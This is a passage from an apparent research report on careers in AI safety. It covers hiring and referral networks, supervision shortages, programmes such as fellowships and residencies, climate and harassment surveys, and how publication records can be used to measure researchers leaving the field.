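Most rejected applicants learn little from being rejected. Seven interviewees saw giving more feedback as one of the best ways for the field to improve. Without feedback, an applicant can't tell whether she lacks a skill, described her experience badly or applied at a bad time, so she can't decide sensibly whether to train, try again or stop. At least one organisation now sends general feedback to everyone it rejected at the same stage, which takes much less time than writing to each person.

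### Testing for commitment

Employers also want to know whether applicants care about preventing serious harm from AI. In 2026, five people involved in hiring described questions that in practice tested familiarity with the community, such as which events applicants had attended, which programmes they had completed and whether they knew the vocabulary. Someone who began to worry about AI after 20 years in local government may be fully committed and still do badly on such questions. In the first round of interviews, some hiring managers appeared to mistake a lack of background knowledge for a lack of commitment.

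Hiring criteria are often vague. Employers had asked one recruiter to look for taste, judgement and a distinctive online presence, without defining any of them. Nine applicants said they did not know which signals mattered, and three organisations said they found credentials from elsewhere hard to interpret. An applicant with ten years' experience in product development heard that building something would show initiative, but nobody could say what to build. A public-health specialist with a long career in government said several people had described former officials as too rigid for AI safety, although public-health work often involves making decisions about new problems with little information.

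There is still a reasonable case for checking commitment. In a small organisation, the person who runs the office this year may be choosing projects next year. In a reply to the first round of interviews, a former head of a small regional AI safety group argued that an employer who hires someone without this commitment has to limit that person's promotion, which is also awkward. Another organisation might later hire the same person for a job that requires this commitment.

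People in the field disagree about how long outsiders need to learn what they are missing. Several employers thought a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist jobs in a few weeks. One described a senior recruit with no background in AI safety who had done so and made the organisation much more efficient. The former group leader doubted that anyone could learn so quickly without a lot of individual mentoring.

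Whether employers should test candidates' familiarity with the field probably depends on the job. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, organisations can usually recruit outsiders for finance and legal work, but programme managers and people who recruit for the field need to know it well. Such a test makes sense for someone who will choose next year's fellows, but for an accountant it mostly shrinks the pool of candidates.

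This kind of screening can, without anyone intending it, produce homophily, the tendency to form ties with people like oneself. In Schneider's terms this is selection, so no retention rate includes the people it turns away.

### Hiring people one already knows

Applicants and employers both say hiring depends heavily on informal networks, the personal ties through which people share job news, advice and opinions of one another. The employers Teichman interviewed learned more from having worked with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague's strong endorsement, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references were of little use because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". In the first round of 2026 interviews, which covered generalist jobs, all but one participant said or implied that personal connections were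 the most common way to get one.

*AI Safety Needs Generalists*, the notice for a spring 2026 careers panel, also lists referrals and familiarity with the field as the main routes into such jobs. One of the panellists, Joping Chai, was an exception. She had worked for BCG X, Shopee and Singapore's Public Service Division before the evaluator Apollo Research hired her as its people and operations manager. Employers sometimes hire outsiders, but nobody has published how often.

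Alex Altair, an independent researcher recruiting for his new team, Dovetail, told Transformer that he found it easier to hire people he knew because he could just message them. With a stranger, he said, "now I have to vet you".

A friend's recommendation can save an employer many hours of screening. In a hypothetical example, 25 of 500 applicants would do the job well. Reading CVs lets through 80% of those 25 and 8% of the others, leaving 20 good candidates and 38 weak ones. A work test that is equally accurate, with errors unrelated to those made in reading CVs, leaves 16 good candidates and 3 weak ones, so 84% of those left are good. If each test takes two hours to mark, marking all 58 takes 116 hours. A friend whose recommendations are right 84% of the time can give the employer the same confidence in a candidate in one conversation. But if the employer's friends know only five of the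 25 good candidates, an employer who relies on them will miss the other 20.

Transformer describes researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area who live together, date each other and work in the same few buildings as their funders. METR has hired people from 80,000 Hours, Coefficient Giving and another funder. It began as a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

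None of this proves that anyone got a job or a grant unfairly. Transformer's sources thought that people generally handled these conflicts of interest in good faith, and academics often marry each other too. The ties can still put newcomers without them at a disadvantage, because those newcomers won't hear about jobs socially. The ties may also discourage criticism. One applicant in 2026 kept quiet about the faults of a hiring process because the organisation also provided references and was in close contact with other possible employers.

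A close circle can also make its members feel little need to talk to anyone else. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, has written about why safety researchers outside universities don't publish at the usual machine-learning conferences. He lists "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me" as one of the common answers.

### Too few people to supervise

Teichman traces much of this caution to a shortage of supervisors. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality falls, so even organisations with money to spend can't take on many beginners. They look instead for people who can choose their own research problems and work alone from the start. A bad hire uses up supervision that someone else needed.

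If each senior researcher could supervise four newcomers, the 2,000 or more fellows expected to graduate in 2026 would need at least 500 supervisors. The 2025 headcount found about 600 technical staff at all levels, many of them presumably junior.

The shortage also makes it matter a great deal who leaves, which a retention rate doesn't show because it counts every departure equally. A junior researcher's departure opens a place for another beginner, but when a senior researcher who supervises four juniors leaves, the field loses her work and may lose those four places too.

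MATS has an interest in this explanation because fellowships are a solution to the problem it describes. A mentor who has watched a fellow work for three months can give the kind of reference employers want. But some employers told Teichman that three months was often too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently or did well only under close supervision.

Some large organisations had enough senior staff to grow, but internal headcount rules prevented it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. The limit in those cases must be strict standards or selectors who don't trust their own judgement.

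Another barrier to some jobs at AI companies, Teichman found, is that nobody can learn the work elsewhere. One such job is building a safety researcher's method for reducing harmful answers into a product without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. The companies mostly give this work to engineers they already employ. Fellows have a better chance at research posts, particularly if they specialise in an area such as evaluating language models.

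Employers also expected AI to make entry harder for beginners. Experienced engineers notice when an AI agent has designed software badly and tell it how to improve the design, while juniors often accept code that someone later has to rewrite. The organisations Teichman spoke to expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. This could prolong the shortage of supervisors, since people usually learn to judge research by first doing its routine parts.

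Research managers could relieve some of the pressure and don't have to be outstanding scientists, but they are among the hardest people to find. Employers disagree about where to look. In the first round of 2026 interviews, one employer argued that a good project manager from another industry would struggle without a research background. Another argued that seniority mattered more and that a manager could pick up the background in weeks. Some organisations had filled these roles with researchers who became managers out of duty, not because the work suited them.

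### Whether caution is worth the wait

Employers have good reasons to prefer people they know, because references are quick to check and a bad hire takes up supervision time, which is scarce on a small team. Hiring quickly also matters because many people in AI safety expect superintelligent AI to transform or destroy society within ten years.

Long vacancies are hard to reconcile with the need for speed. If powerful AI is only a few years away, six months without a head of operations is a large part of the time left. Yet several people in the 2026 interviews pointed out that posts stay open for months despite hundreds of applications, and some described employers who openly preferred an empty post to the risk of hiring the wrong person. Seven of the professionals found the field's hiring conservative but understood why, and some contrasted it with the risks its funders take on grants.

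Whether waiting makes sense depends partly on how quickly an employer can correct a mistake. In a simplified case, it can hire now, with a 30% chance of choosing badly, or search for six more months and certainly choose well. If it hires now and chooses badly, it dismisses the person after three months and then does the long search, which makes nine months in all. The average delay from hiring now is

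0.3 × 9 = 2.7 months,

compared with six months for the long search. Hiring now is better unless a bad hire also does damage worth more than (6 − 2.7)/0.3 = 11 months of a good employee's work. But if the employer takes a year to dismiss someone, the average delay rises to 0.3 × 18 = 5.4 months, and damage worth just over two months is enough to justify waiting.

Some bad hires could do serious damage, for instance by leaking confidential research or losing a government's trust. Managers may also be slow to dismiss a friend or housemate, so the social ties that make references easy to get could also add to the harm from a bad hire.

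Long vacancies may reflect a shortage of suitable candidates rather than too much caution by employers. An organisation may want someone with both long experience and a strong commitment to AI safety, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that most candidates have only one of the two. The leader of one small research organisation told the 2026 interviewers that hiring was not among its main problems, because a referral had filled its last difficult post. Nobody in these interviews counted vacancies or measured how long they lasted, and employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed.

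A financial services recruiter who commented on the 2026 interviews said that firms in that industry accept occasional bad hires as normal and see unfilled posts as the bigger danger. One of the professionals had gone through hiring at several big technology companies and thought the best of them made an offer to the first candidate who met every requirement. A small non-profit can absorb fewer bad hires than a bank, but it could still set a deadline for choosing the best person available.

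### People who stop trying

The 18 professionals in the study had about 15 years' experience on average, and most had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences. At least three had given up secure, well-paid jobs while supporting a family. Three had won a career-change grant or a paid fellowship. Three others could afford the career change but knew people who could not.

Seven of the 18 applicants interviewed had come to feel they could not keep going. Even if the sample were random, the share among all such applicants could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 64%. One person complained of "gates and keys and locks that you don't understand". Former participants in career-change programmes said that many in their cohorts had turned to other work, including people with long experience in technology and finance.

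Fellowship retention figures such as MATS's 80% also exclude these people, but the field still loses something when they leave, because mentors and course organisers had spent time on them.

Five of the professionals had started their own projects instead, including consultancies and new organisations, and three more were considering it. One interviewee worried that this would produce many unconnected efforts when existing projects needed help to grow, but also thought that trying many things might be the best approach when nobody knows what will work. These founders are as hard to classify in a headcount as unfunded independent researchers.

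### Attempts to widen entry

The Anthropic Residency is aimed at people with long careers in other technical fields. Its latest applications closed on 22 November 2026. Anthropic invited professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and very senior engineers, and did not require a background in machine learning. Residents spend six weeks, three months or six months on a problem that Anthropic's researchers have outlined. Each has an Anthropic mentor, a computing budget and time set aside for study.

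The residency pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, which comes to about $40,000 for six weeks at the lowest rate and $250,000 for six months at the highest. That removes much of the financial risk that stops people with families from changing careers. The residency could also ease the shortage of supervisors, since people who have already led research teams may soon be able to supervise others, but at first each resident takes up a mentor's time. Anthropic hopes all the residents will be able to continue in AI research afterwards, at Anthropic or elsewhere, though some of that research could be capabilities work.

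The residency builds on Anthropic's four-month fellowship, which the company advertised to promising technical people "regardless of previous experience". Only 1.6% of applicants get in, so the open invitation does not guarantee a varied intake. A newer Anthropic programme, *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, recruits philosophers, economists, cognitive scientists, lawyers and policy experts for four months at $100,000 to $167,000. Part of their job is to make Claude, the company's model, better at reasoning in their own subjects, so not all of their work is safety work.

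Generalists have had fewer programmes of their own. The first Generator Residency brought 27 of them to Berkeley for three months in summer 2026, with experienced generalists and researchers as mentors. *what 27 ai safety generalists are building this summer* lists their projects, which include a candidate directory for several organisations to share and a free three-day workshop for professionals considering a move into AI safety. cleverhack lists two more programmes that came out of the residency, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals and a course in Washington for technical people who want to work in policy.

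Employers told Teichman about cheaper changes they would suggest. One was for mentors to give every departing fellow a standard evaluation of their research judgement, speed, communication and independence. This would make references easier to compare, but it would help only people who had already won a fellowship. Another was a four-week work trial, which would let organisations assess four or five times as many people as a longer fellowship does. This would give people the organisations don't know more chances to prove themselves, provided they could take four weeks off work.

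One of the 2026 interviewees suggested a bigger reform, modelled on the former US Presidential Management Fellowship. Graduates in any subject sat one national assessment of skills such as writing and analysing problems. Every federal agency recognised a pass, and successful candidates had two paid years to see whether the work suited them. AI safety has no single employer to run such a scheme, but several organisations could agree to accept the same test.

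Another approach avoids the hiring problem by training people to work on AI safety in the jobs they already have. *What I learnt co-leading an AI Safety bootcamp* (Hernandez, 2026) describes a five-day residential course in England for 19 senior legal, governance and risk professionals from 12 jurisdictions. Most had little or no earlier contact with AI safety events or effective altruism. The course taught them to judge AI companies' safety claims when buying or approving AI systems. A lawyer who returns to her firm and writes stricter contracts is working to prevent harm from AI, but a headcount of AI safety organisations would not include her.

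## What surveys and testimony show about climate

How colleagues treat people after they are hired may also affect whether they stay. Climate is members' daily experience of a workplace or community, including belonging, respect, harassment and freedom to disagree. The best evidence on climate and leaving comes from American universities, where one team has both employment records and a survey that included people who had left.

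### Professors who left

Spoon, LaBerge and colleagues (2023), in *Gender and retention patterns among U.S. faculty*, studied 245,270 tenured and tenure-track professors at 391 universities between 2011 and 2020. Women were more likely than men to leave at every career stage. CU Boulder's announcement of the study, *Harsh workplace climate is pushing women out of academia* (2023), reports that women were 6% more likely than men to leave each year as assistant professors and 19% more likely as full professors. For example, if 5% of male full professors left each year, about 6% of female full professors would. In a presentation of their results, Spoon and colleagues calculated that such differences add up over a whole career to the loss of an extra one in five women.

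The gender gap in leaving varied a lot between fields. After adjusting for career age, training and the employer's prestige, Spoon and colleagues found no area of science, technology, engineering or maths in which women assistant professors were more likely to leave than men. The gaps were larger in other subjects and among tenured professors.

The team also surveyed more than 10,000 current and former professors. It asked those who had left a job whether they had felt pushed out or pulled towards a better one, and asked the others how they would feel if they left. Women were more likely than men to feel pushed and less likely to feel pulled. The reason women gave most often for leaving was workplace climate, which included dysfunctional leadership, harassment, discrimination and a feeling of not belonging. Men were about as likely as women to leave for a better work-life balance, according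 to CU Boulder.

Women and men gave different reasons for leaving even where they left at the same rate. In the parts of academia most similar to AI safety, women reported more problems with workplace climate but left no more often than men. Equal exit rates in AI safety would therefore not show that women and men were treated equally well.

The survey also had an open question about what needed to change. In *Devaluation underlies gendered US faculty departures across disciplines and institutions*, Spoon, Mendy and colleagues (2026) sorted 6,615 answers into 12 topics. Women and men differed most on devaluation, defined as feeling excluded, disrespected, mistreated or held to different standards. In a statistical model, devaluation accounted for more of the gender gap in leaving than the other 11 topics combined, though Spoon and colleagues warn that the model does not establish a cause.

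| Share who mentioned devaluation | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Professors in post in 2021 | 38% | 16% |
| Those in post in 2021 who left within two years | 45% | 14% |
| Former professors who had left academia | 48% | 22% |

The people in the second row described their jobs before they left. Spoon and colleagues take the gap between women and men in that row as a sign that former professors were not just remembering their old jobs as worse than they had been. If feeling devalued drives women out, women who later left should have mentioned it more often than women in general did. They mentioned it only seven percentage points more often, and with 42 women in the group, that difference could easily be chance. The link with wanting to leave is much clearer, since 56% of women considering leaving mentioned devaluation, compared with 36% of other women.

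Only 14% of invited professors replied to the survey, and people with strong feelings may have been more likely to write an answer. The study included only people who had become professors, so it left out women who felt devalued as students and left before reaching that point.

The gender gap in devaluation was 39 points in engineering but only 18 in computer science, one of the smallest of any subject. The gap had no clear relation to the share of women in a subject, which Spoon and colleagues regard as evidence against tokenism as the main explanation. This is only weak evidence against Kanter's theory, because the study covered just 29 subjects and could have missed a moderate relationship, and because Kanter was writing about the proportions in a work group rather than a whole discipline.

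### People who work in AI

*Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot survey of people who research or apply AI. The survey ran from November 2023 to March 2024 and received 796 complete replies, slightly more than half from academia. Most respondents were satisfied with their employer. On questions about belonging, misconduct, pay, growth and well-being, men gave the fewest unfavourable answers, women gave more, and people of other genders gave the most. Disabled people and people who weren't straight also reported worse experiences than their colleagues, and Black and Latino respondents reported worse experiences than East and South Asian respondents.

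Almost half the sample (384 people) had experienced microaggressions, meaning small slights or insults, because they belonged to an underrepresented group. Of the 92 respondents with a disability or chronic condition, 46% did not feel comfortable talking to their employer about their difficulties.

One question asked how often people had thought about leaving their employer for reasons connected with diversity and inclusion. About 66% never had, and 19% had done so at least several times a year. Women and people of other minority genders made up 77% of this second group, compared with 70% of the whole sample, a difference that chance could explain (*p* = 0.058). Disabled respondents had thought about leaving significantly more often than others. These answers don't show how many people actually left their employer or the field.

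Abdulsalam and colleagues recruited largely through groups for women and for Black, Latino, queer and disabled people in AI, so their overall percentages don't describe AI workers in general. Women made up 61% of their respondents, compared with about 22% of the AI workforce. Comparisons between groups are more useful, but they could be misleading if unhappy women were more likely to hear about the survey than unhappy men. The 67 respondents from Google DeepMind gave slightly more favorable answers than people at other employers, though the difference was not statistically significant. The published results don't separate safety researchers from other respondents.

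*Abstracted Away* (Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, 2026) looks more closely at how someone comes to feel out of place. The three are graduate students in the United States who study the social effects of AI and felt like outsiders in computing. Over six months they recorded 16 hours of conversation about their experiences, then looked for common themes in their notes. They use "alienation" to mean feeling out of place when one's ideas aren't valued and one can't trust other people's intentions.

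One of their examples is a data science assignment that used medical records to predict insurance risk. Students had to delete people whose data were far from the norm, and the authors realised that the deleted group included people like them. A discussion question raised the ethical problem, but the assignment continued as before, and because a program marked the work, they had no way to object. At the time, they assumed their discomfort came from inexperience. They later had trouble finding mentors in computer science who shared their values, and looked to fields such as law and health policy.

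Raman and colleagues' account shows how objecting to a method can lead someone to doubt whether they belong, even if nobody is rude. It can't show how common such alienation is, because it comes from three people who chose to write about it, all of whom were still doing AI research. A newcomer who thinks AI safety is working on the wrong problems could develop the same doubt, but Raman and colleagues did not study that field.

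### Alignment researchers in 2024

In 2024, a company that was new to alignment surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one among the alignment researchers, compared with about two to one among the effective altruists. Most of the alignment researchers were under 30. About 55% leaned progressive, and only four people called themselves conservative. More than 60% supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically.

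The company recruited people through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and gave $40 to charity for each eligible reply. One critic, who had abandoned the questionnaire partway through, suspected that it had mostly attracted junior people with time to spare. The company replied that about 80% of the alignment respondents had funding, about 75% had done the work for more than a year, and some came from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. Most were therefore probably real alignment researchers, but they may not have been typical. The response rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many people saw the posts.

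A ratio of nine men to one woman in a sample this size means about a dozen women. Even if the sample had been random, women's true share could have been anywhere from about 5% to 17%. The survey also covered only technical researchers. Among applicants to the summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 rounds of MATS, AI governance appealed more to women, while mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour, appealed more to men. So a survey that included governance would probably have found a higher share of women.

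Among respondents with less than six months' experience, the ratio of men to women was closer to five to one. More women may have begun to join the field, or women may have been leaving sooner than men, but the difference depends on only a handful of people.

The questionnaire covered personality, moral values and opinions about research, but not how colleagues treated respondents. The closest topic it covered was what respondents thought their community valued. Respondents in both groups greatly overestimated how much other members valued high intelligence, and underestimated how much those members valued hard work and getting on with people. A newcomer who believes only brilliance counts might give up too early, though nobody has tested this.

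### Satisfaction among effective altruists

Surveys of effective altruists ask more directly about satisfaction and staying, but many respondents don't work on AI. About a year after FTX collapsed, Moss, Elsey and Sleegers surveyed 398 people for *Updates on community health survey results* (2024). Average satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, down from 7.0 just after the collapse. About 39% had become less engaged over the past year and 29% more.

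Of the 304 people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 22% said the way the community chose its priorities was a very important reason. The figures were 20% for leadership, 19% for diversity and inclusion, 18% for scandals and 16% for too much focus on AI and the far future. When less important reasons were included, diversity and inclusion came up most often, in 38% of answers. That category also included the few people who thought the community paid these issues too much attention. People who found the survey through a forum post that also advertised a survey on harassment were more likely to mention diversity than people who were emailed.

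Most of the people who gave these reasons for dissatisfaction were still involved. Only 4% had stopped working on all effective altruist projects. Another 31% still promoted the projects but had stopped using the name "EA". An alignment researcher who did the same would have distanced herself from the movement without leaving AI safety.

In the movement's larger 2024 survey, which had about 2,000 respondents, about 86% thought they were likely to still be involved in three years and 5% thought it unlikely. Men were slightly more likely than others to expect to stay, and slightly more satisfied (7.2 compared with 6.9). People who gave AI risk a higher priority tended to be more satisfied, but were about as likely as others to expect to stay.

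People who joined before 2010 gave an average satisfaction score of 6.3, compared with 7.6 for those who joined in 2024. Moss pointed out the same pattern in earlier surveys. This is the opposite of what we would expect if dissatisfied people tended to leave, since the early members who remained should then be the most satisfied. The pattern shows that people can stay in this community for many years without liking it very much, as Hirschman's idea of loyalty would suggest. It doesn't prove that dissatisfied people stay, because satisfaction may fall over time faster than departures can raise the average.

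### The case for Athena

Athena is an alignment research mentoring programme for women and people of other marginalised genders. *Announcing Athena* (2023) describes alignment as a male-dominated field whose culture can seem unwelcoming at first. It lists obstacles that women may face, including bias, family duties, isolation and unwanted romantic approaches from male colleagues. It argues that more varied research teams would have better ideas.

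Some readers thought the research behind these arguments was poor. One checked the cited sources and found that one study had followed a single project group of seven women and another had surveyed 74 members of a programme for women in science, both without a control group. Another reader cited a review of academic hiring that found women were treated at least as well as men in computer science. Several readers, including one of the sceptics, preferred the simpler argument that AI safety needs every good researcher it can get, so it shouldn't put women off.

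The discussion itself illustrated the problem it was about. One woman wrote that the long, critical comments were discouraging and would put her off starting a project in AI safety. A critic replied that many people shared his doubts about favouring women but kept quiet for fear of being called bigoted. Both thought their own side found it hard to speak, and freedom to disagree is part of a community's climate.

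Claire Short, Athena's founder, later regretted emphasising those papers. She had based the programme mainly on interviews with women in alignment and effective altruism, and one of her aims was to keep qualified women who might otherwise leave. The randomised trials of mentoring in engineering and economics would have been stronger evidence for her plan.

Athena's first round, in early 2024, had 13 fellows and 12 mentors. It began with a week in Oxford, followed by two months of remote mentoring. In Manifund's *Athena 2.0*, a fundraising appeal for a second round, Short reported that some participants had gone on to MATS and similar programmes. Ten of the 12 people who answered one survey question believed that Athena offered help with entering the field that they couldn't find elsewhere. The alignment researcher Neel Nanda asked how many would have got into MATS anyway. Short hadn't asked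 participants and wasn't sure that asking them was the best way to find out.

*AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women (Fall 2025)* (2025) advertised a later ten-week round. Athena's groups are too small by themselves to show an effect on retention.

### Accounts of misconduct

In the discussion of *Announcing Athena*, a woman who had worked full-time in AI safety for five years wrote that the community was much less openly hostile to women than neighbouring ones. But for a while, she wrote, it felt as if every senior researcher she asked for mentoring tried to date her instead, then avoided her when she said no. She said that most of these men were respectful and that it became a problem only because it happened so often, but that it had seriously damaged her career.

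Arithmetic shows why this could happen in a field with few women. Suppose each man asks out one female colleague a year. In a group of 50 men and 50 women, each woman is asked out once a year on average. In a group of 90 men and 10 women, the average is nine times, although the men behave the same way. If the men are also the available mentors and withdraw after a refusal, she loses the references and introductions that employers in this field rely on. The woman who wrote the comment stayed, but someone with fewer contacts might not have been able to.

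In early 2023, TIME magazine published women's allegations of sexual harassment and abuse in effective altruism. An AI researcher who says she spoke to TIME later published her own account under the pseudonym Lucretia. She believes two things held back her career in alignment: her experience of a sexually abusive "pickup artist" subculture, and retaliation by an AI community in Silicon Valley after she reported harm. She says the subculture overlapped with part of the AI safety community in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Silicon Valley.

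Lucretia blames conditions as well as individuals. She describes shared houses controlled by a few men, no working complaints procedure, and large differences in power between wealthy researchers and young women trying to enter the field. She thinks newcomers with visa problems or few friends are especially vulnerable. She warns that the accused man may choose and pay informal mediators, and suggests that women may be safer at companies with human resources departments.

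She has since found an AI research community in another city that she describes as safe and welcoming. If her account is accurate, she left a local community because of its climate but stayed in AI research. She may also have left AI safety, depending on what she now works on.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, responded to concerns about harassment by commissioning a survey on the subject. Moss and colleagues distributed it alongside their own survey in the winter of 2023–24. In their own survey, 3% of the people who gave reasons for dissatisfaction described harassment scandals as very important. Lucretia thanked members of the movement for genuinely trying to address the problem. Her account of the retaliation gives only one side of a dispute, and it is hard to check because she writes under a pseudonym and uses invented names for some of the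 people involved.

Testimony like this can identify practices that organisations should look into, such as letting an accused person choose the mediator. It is more convincing when people who don't know each other describe the same practice. It can't prove that a particular person is guilty, or show how common misconduct is or whether AI safety has more of it than other male-dominated technical fields. The number of public accounts is also a poor measure of how common misconduct is. Press coverage may encourage more women to come forward, while fear of retaliation keeps others silent, and those who have left the field may see little reason to write about it.

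### Money, exhaustion and doubt

Money is the best-documented of the other pressures on people in AI safety. About a fifth of the alignment researchers surveyed in 2024 had no funding for their work, and MATS fellows have named unstable funding as one of their main worries about staying in the field. A researcher who has to apply for a new grant every few months may also be less willing to complain about a colleague who knows the funders, though no survey has covered this.

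There is less evidence on burnout, which none of these surveys measured among AI safety researchers. In the 2024 survey of effective altruists, 37% said their involvement had improved their mental health and 14% said it had made it worse. Highly engaged members were more likely than others to report both harm (18% compared with 9%) and a benefit (40% compared with 33%). Those who had suffered most may have left before the survey. Alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on sensitivity to negative emotion, which might make them more prone to burnout.

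Believing that time is short could add to the strain. Most of the alignment researchers surveyed in 2024 did not expect artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things people can, within five years, but they thought most of their colleagues did. A researcher who believes this about her colleagues may feel pressure to hurry that few of them would endorse. Urgency might also keep people in the field, because leaving seems irresponsible when the danger is close. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger, and opinions about timing have probably changed since 2024.

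Some of Moss and colleagues' respondents complained about groupthink, overconfidence and the community's focus on AI. In a 2024 survey, effective altruists overestimated how promising other members thought work on AI risk was. A member with doubts may therefore be less alone than she thinks, and might leave a group that mostly agrees with her. This is a guess, and so is the idea that disagreement pushes researchers out of AI safety itself. Some staff at AI companies have also been afraid to speak openly, but the evidence for that comes mainly from people who resigned.

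### Linking climate to exit

No published study has measured both climate and exit in the same group of AI safety researchers, so none has shown that climate causes people to leave. The surveys of alignment researchers and effective altruists reached few people who had left, and the accounts of misconduct come from people who chose to write them, so nobody can say how many people have left because of climate. Still, it is reasonable to suspect that climate matters, because it matters to professors' plans and several women have described how it damaged their careers in AI safety.

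A study would need to ask people how they have been treated and then check a few years later whether they were still in the field. Suppose 10% of people who report a good climate leave each year, compared with 15% of those who report a bad one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference after one year, researchers would need about 680 people in each group, which is more than the whole field in the 2025 headcount. After three years, 27% of the first group and 39% of the second would have left, so about 260 people in each group would be enough. Several fellowships could reach that number together.

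The results would still need careful interpretation, because someone who has already decided to leave may judge her colleagues more harshly. Asking the questions early and repeating them every year would help. The fellowships would also need to let an outside organisation collect the answers, since few fellows would criticise a mentor in a survey run by the people who write their references.

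## What publication records show about entry, exit and collaboration

Surveys tend to miss people who have left a field, but publication records include both leavers and stayers, as long as they published something. It is hard to tell who has left, because a career that has ended looks the same in these records as a long gap between papers.

### Dating an exit by the last paper

Researchers usually take an author's first paper as entry and the last one as exit. Kwiek and Szymula (2024), in *Quantifying attrition in science*, did this for 142,776 scientists in 38 countries who began publishing in 2000 and 232,843 who began in 2010. They dated each exit to the year after the last paper. Because their data ended in 2022, their survival analysis treated anyone who had published in 2019 or later as censored. Of those who began in 2000, about a third stopped publishing within five years and about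 half within ten. Kwiek and Szymula excluded scientists with only one paper, which lowered these rates.

Researchers have not agreed on how long a gap in publishing counts as leaving. *Mapping the gender attrition gap in academic psychology* (2025) uses five years. *Researcher Population Pyramids* (2025) instead counts someone as inactive once the time since their last paper is longer than about 98% of the intervals between authors' papers. A stricter cut-off of 99% would have meant waiting 15 years or more in some countries.

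Counting people as leavers after five years without a paper is nearly useless for AI safety at the moment. At the end of 2026, this rule can identify only people whose last paper appeared in 2021 or earlier, and the three biggest machine-learning conferences accepted 66 safety papers from 2019 to 2021, compared with 744 in 2025. A shorter gap would cover more people but would also misclassify more of those who publish infrequently. Publication delays can also make people who have left look active, since a paper can come out a year after its author leaves.

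Even a correctly dated last paper may not mean that its author has left the field. Kwiek and Szymula acknowledge that people who stop publishing may still teach, run departments or work for companies and governments.

### Authors who come back

The best recent evidence on turnover near AI safety covers all of computer science. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares the authors who posted computer science preprints on arXiv in 2021 with those who did so in 2025.

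| Group | Authors |
|---|---|
| Posted in both 2021 and 2025 | 68,081 |
| Posted in 2021 but not in 2025 | 87,539 |
| Posted for the first time after 2021, and active in 2025 | 203,928 |
| First posted before 2021, absent in 2021, back in 2025 | 36,574 |

56% of the 2021 authors were absent in 2025. If all of them had left for good, computer science would be losing about 19% of its authors a year. But the 36,574 people in the last row were absent in 2021, and anyone who checked the records then could have counted them as leavers.

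Entry is just as easy to misread, because an author's first AI safety paper may come after 20 years as a professor working on another subject. Similarly, about three quarters of the people who posted their first computer science preprint between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere.

Li and colleagues also followed people whose first computer science publication appeared between 2010 and 2022. Among those who wrote it with an established computer scientist, 70.7% published in computer science again within three years, compared with 51.5% of those whose co-authors were all newcomers too. Crane's account of research clusters would predict this difference. But a team of newcomers may be undergraduates writing up a course project, with no plans for a research career. An established co-author can also add the newcomer's name to later papers.

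The retention rate here depends more on how retention is measured than on who the co-author was. Among people with an established co-author, the rate is 71% by one measure but only 41.4% when it counts just those who published in the third year itself.

Authors who disappear tend to have published little. Those absent in 2025 averaged 0.34 papers in 2021, with credit for each paper split equally among its authors, while those who continued averaged 0.70. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) found the same pattern at two big machine-learning conferences, where the authors who stopped appearing after 2013 were mostly junior, with few papers and citations. The field therefore loses less research than the number of missing authors suggests, although some of them might have become productive later.

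### Authors who change conferences

A researcher who starts sending papers to different conferences will seem to have left the field if nobody checks the new ones. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) measured how often this happens in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. It identified 5,403 researchers who had published at least three NLP papers between 2015 and 2020, with NLP making up at least half of their output. Of these, 4,181 (77%) published NLP papers again between 2021 and 2026.

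The 4,181 researchers were still working on NLP, but many were moving away from its conferences. On average, about four fifths of their papers appeared at NLP venues in 2020, compared with 63% in 2025. The share at general machine-learning venues rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31% in 2025. Jurgens detected this shift by tracking 23 venues of both kinds and having a language model classify each paper's subject without being given its venue. If he had tracked only NLP venues, some of these researchers would have appeared to leave the field.

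Of the growth at general venues, 58% came from researchers sending work on the same topics to different venues. They may have had good reason to switch, since papers at general venues received 75 to 118% more citations than similar papers at NLP venues. New researchers are also turning to general venues. Among those who began in 2019, 84% published most of their first three papers at NLP venues, compared with 74% of those who began in 2024.

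Jurgens excluded the other 1,222 established researchers from his main analysis, treating them as having left research. Many probably had, but some may have changed subject or joined companies that publish little.

### Work that never reaches a conference

AI companies differ greatly in how much they publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) credits Google and Google DeepMind together with 969 papers on generative AI, OpenAI with 64 and Anthropic with 62, after dividing joint papers among their authors. A researcher who moves from Google DeepMind to Anthropic could easily disappear from publication records while doing more safety work than before. The same study found signs that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. When a company publishes less, its researchers can seem to have left the field even if they haven't changed jobs.

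Searching company websites helps only partly. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) searched those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but it could not count unpublished research and left out work the companies had shared in forms other than papers.

Publication records also miss forum posts. *AI safety* (2020), an early count of the field's papers, already noted that much of the interesting work appeared only as preprints, blog posts or even comments on blogs. *shallow review of technical ai safety 2025* reviewed every Alignment Forum post from the year and every alignment preprint on arXiv. A study of exits would have to search at least as widely.

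### One paper is not an exit

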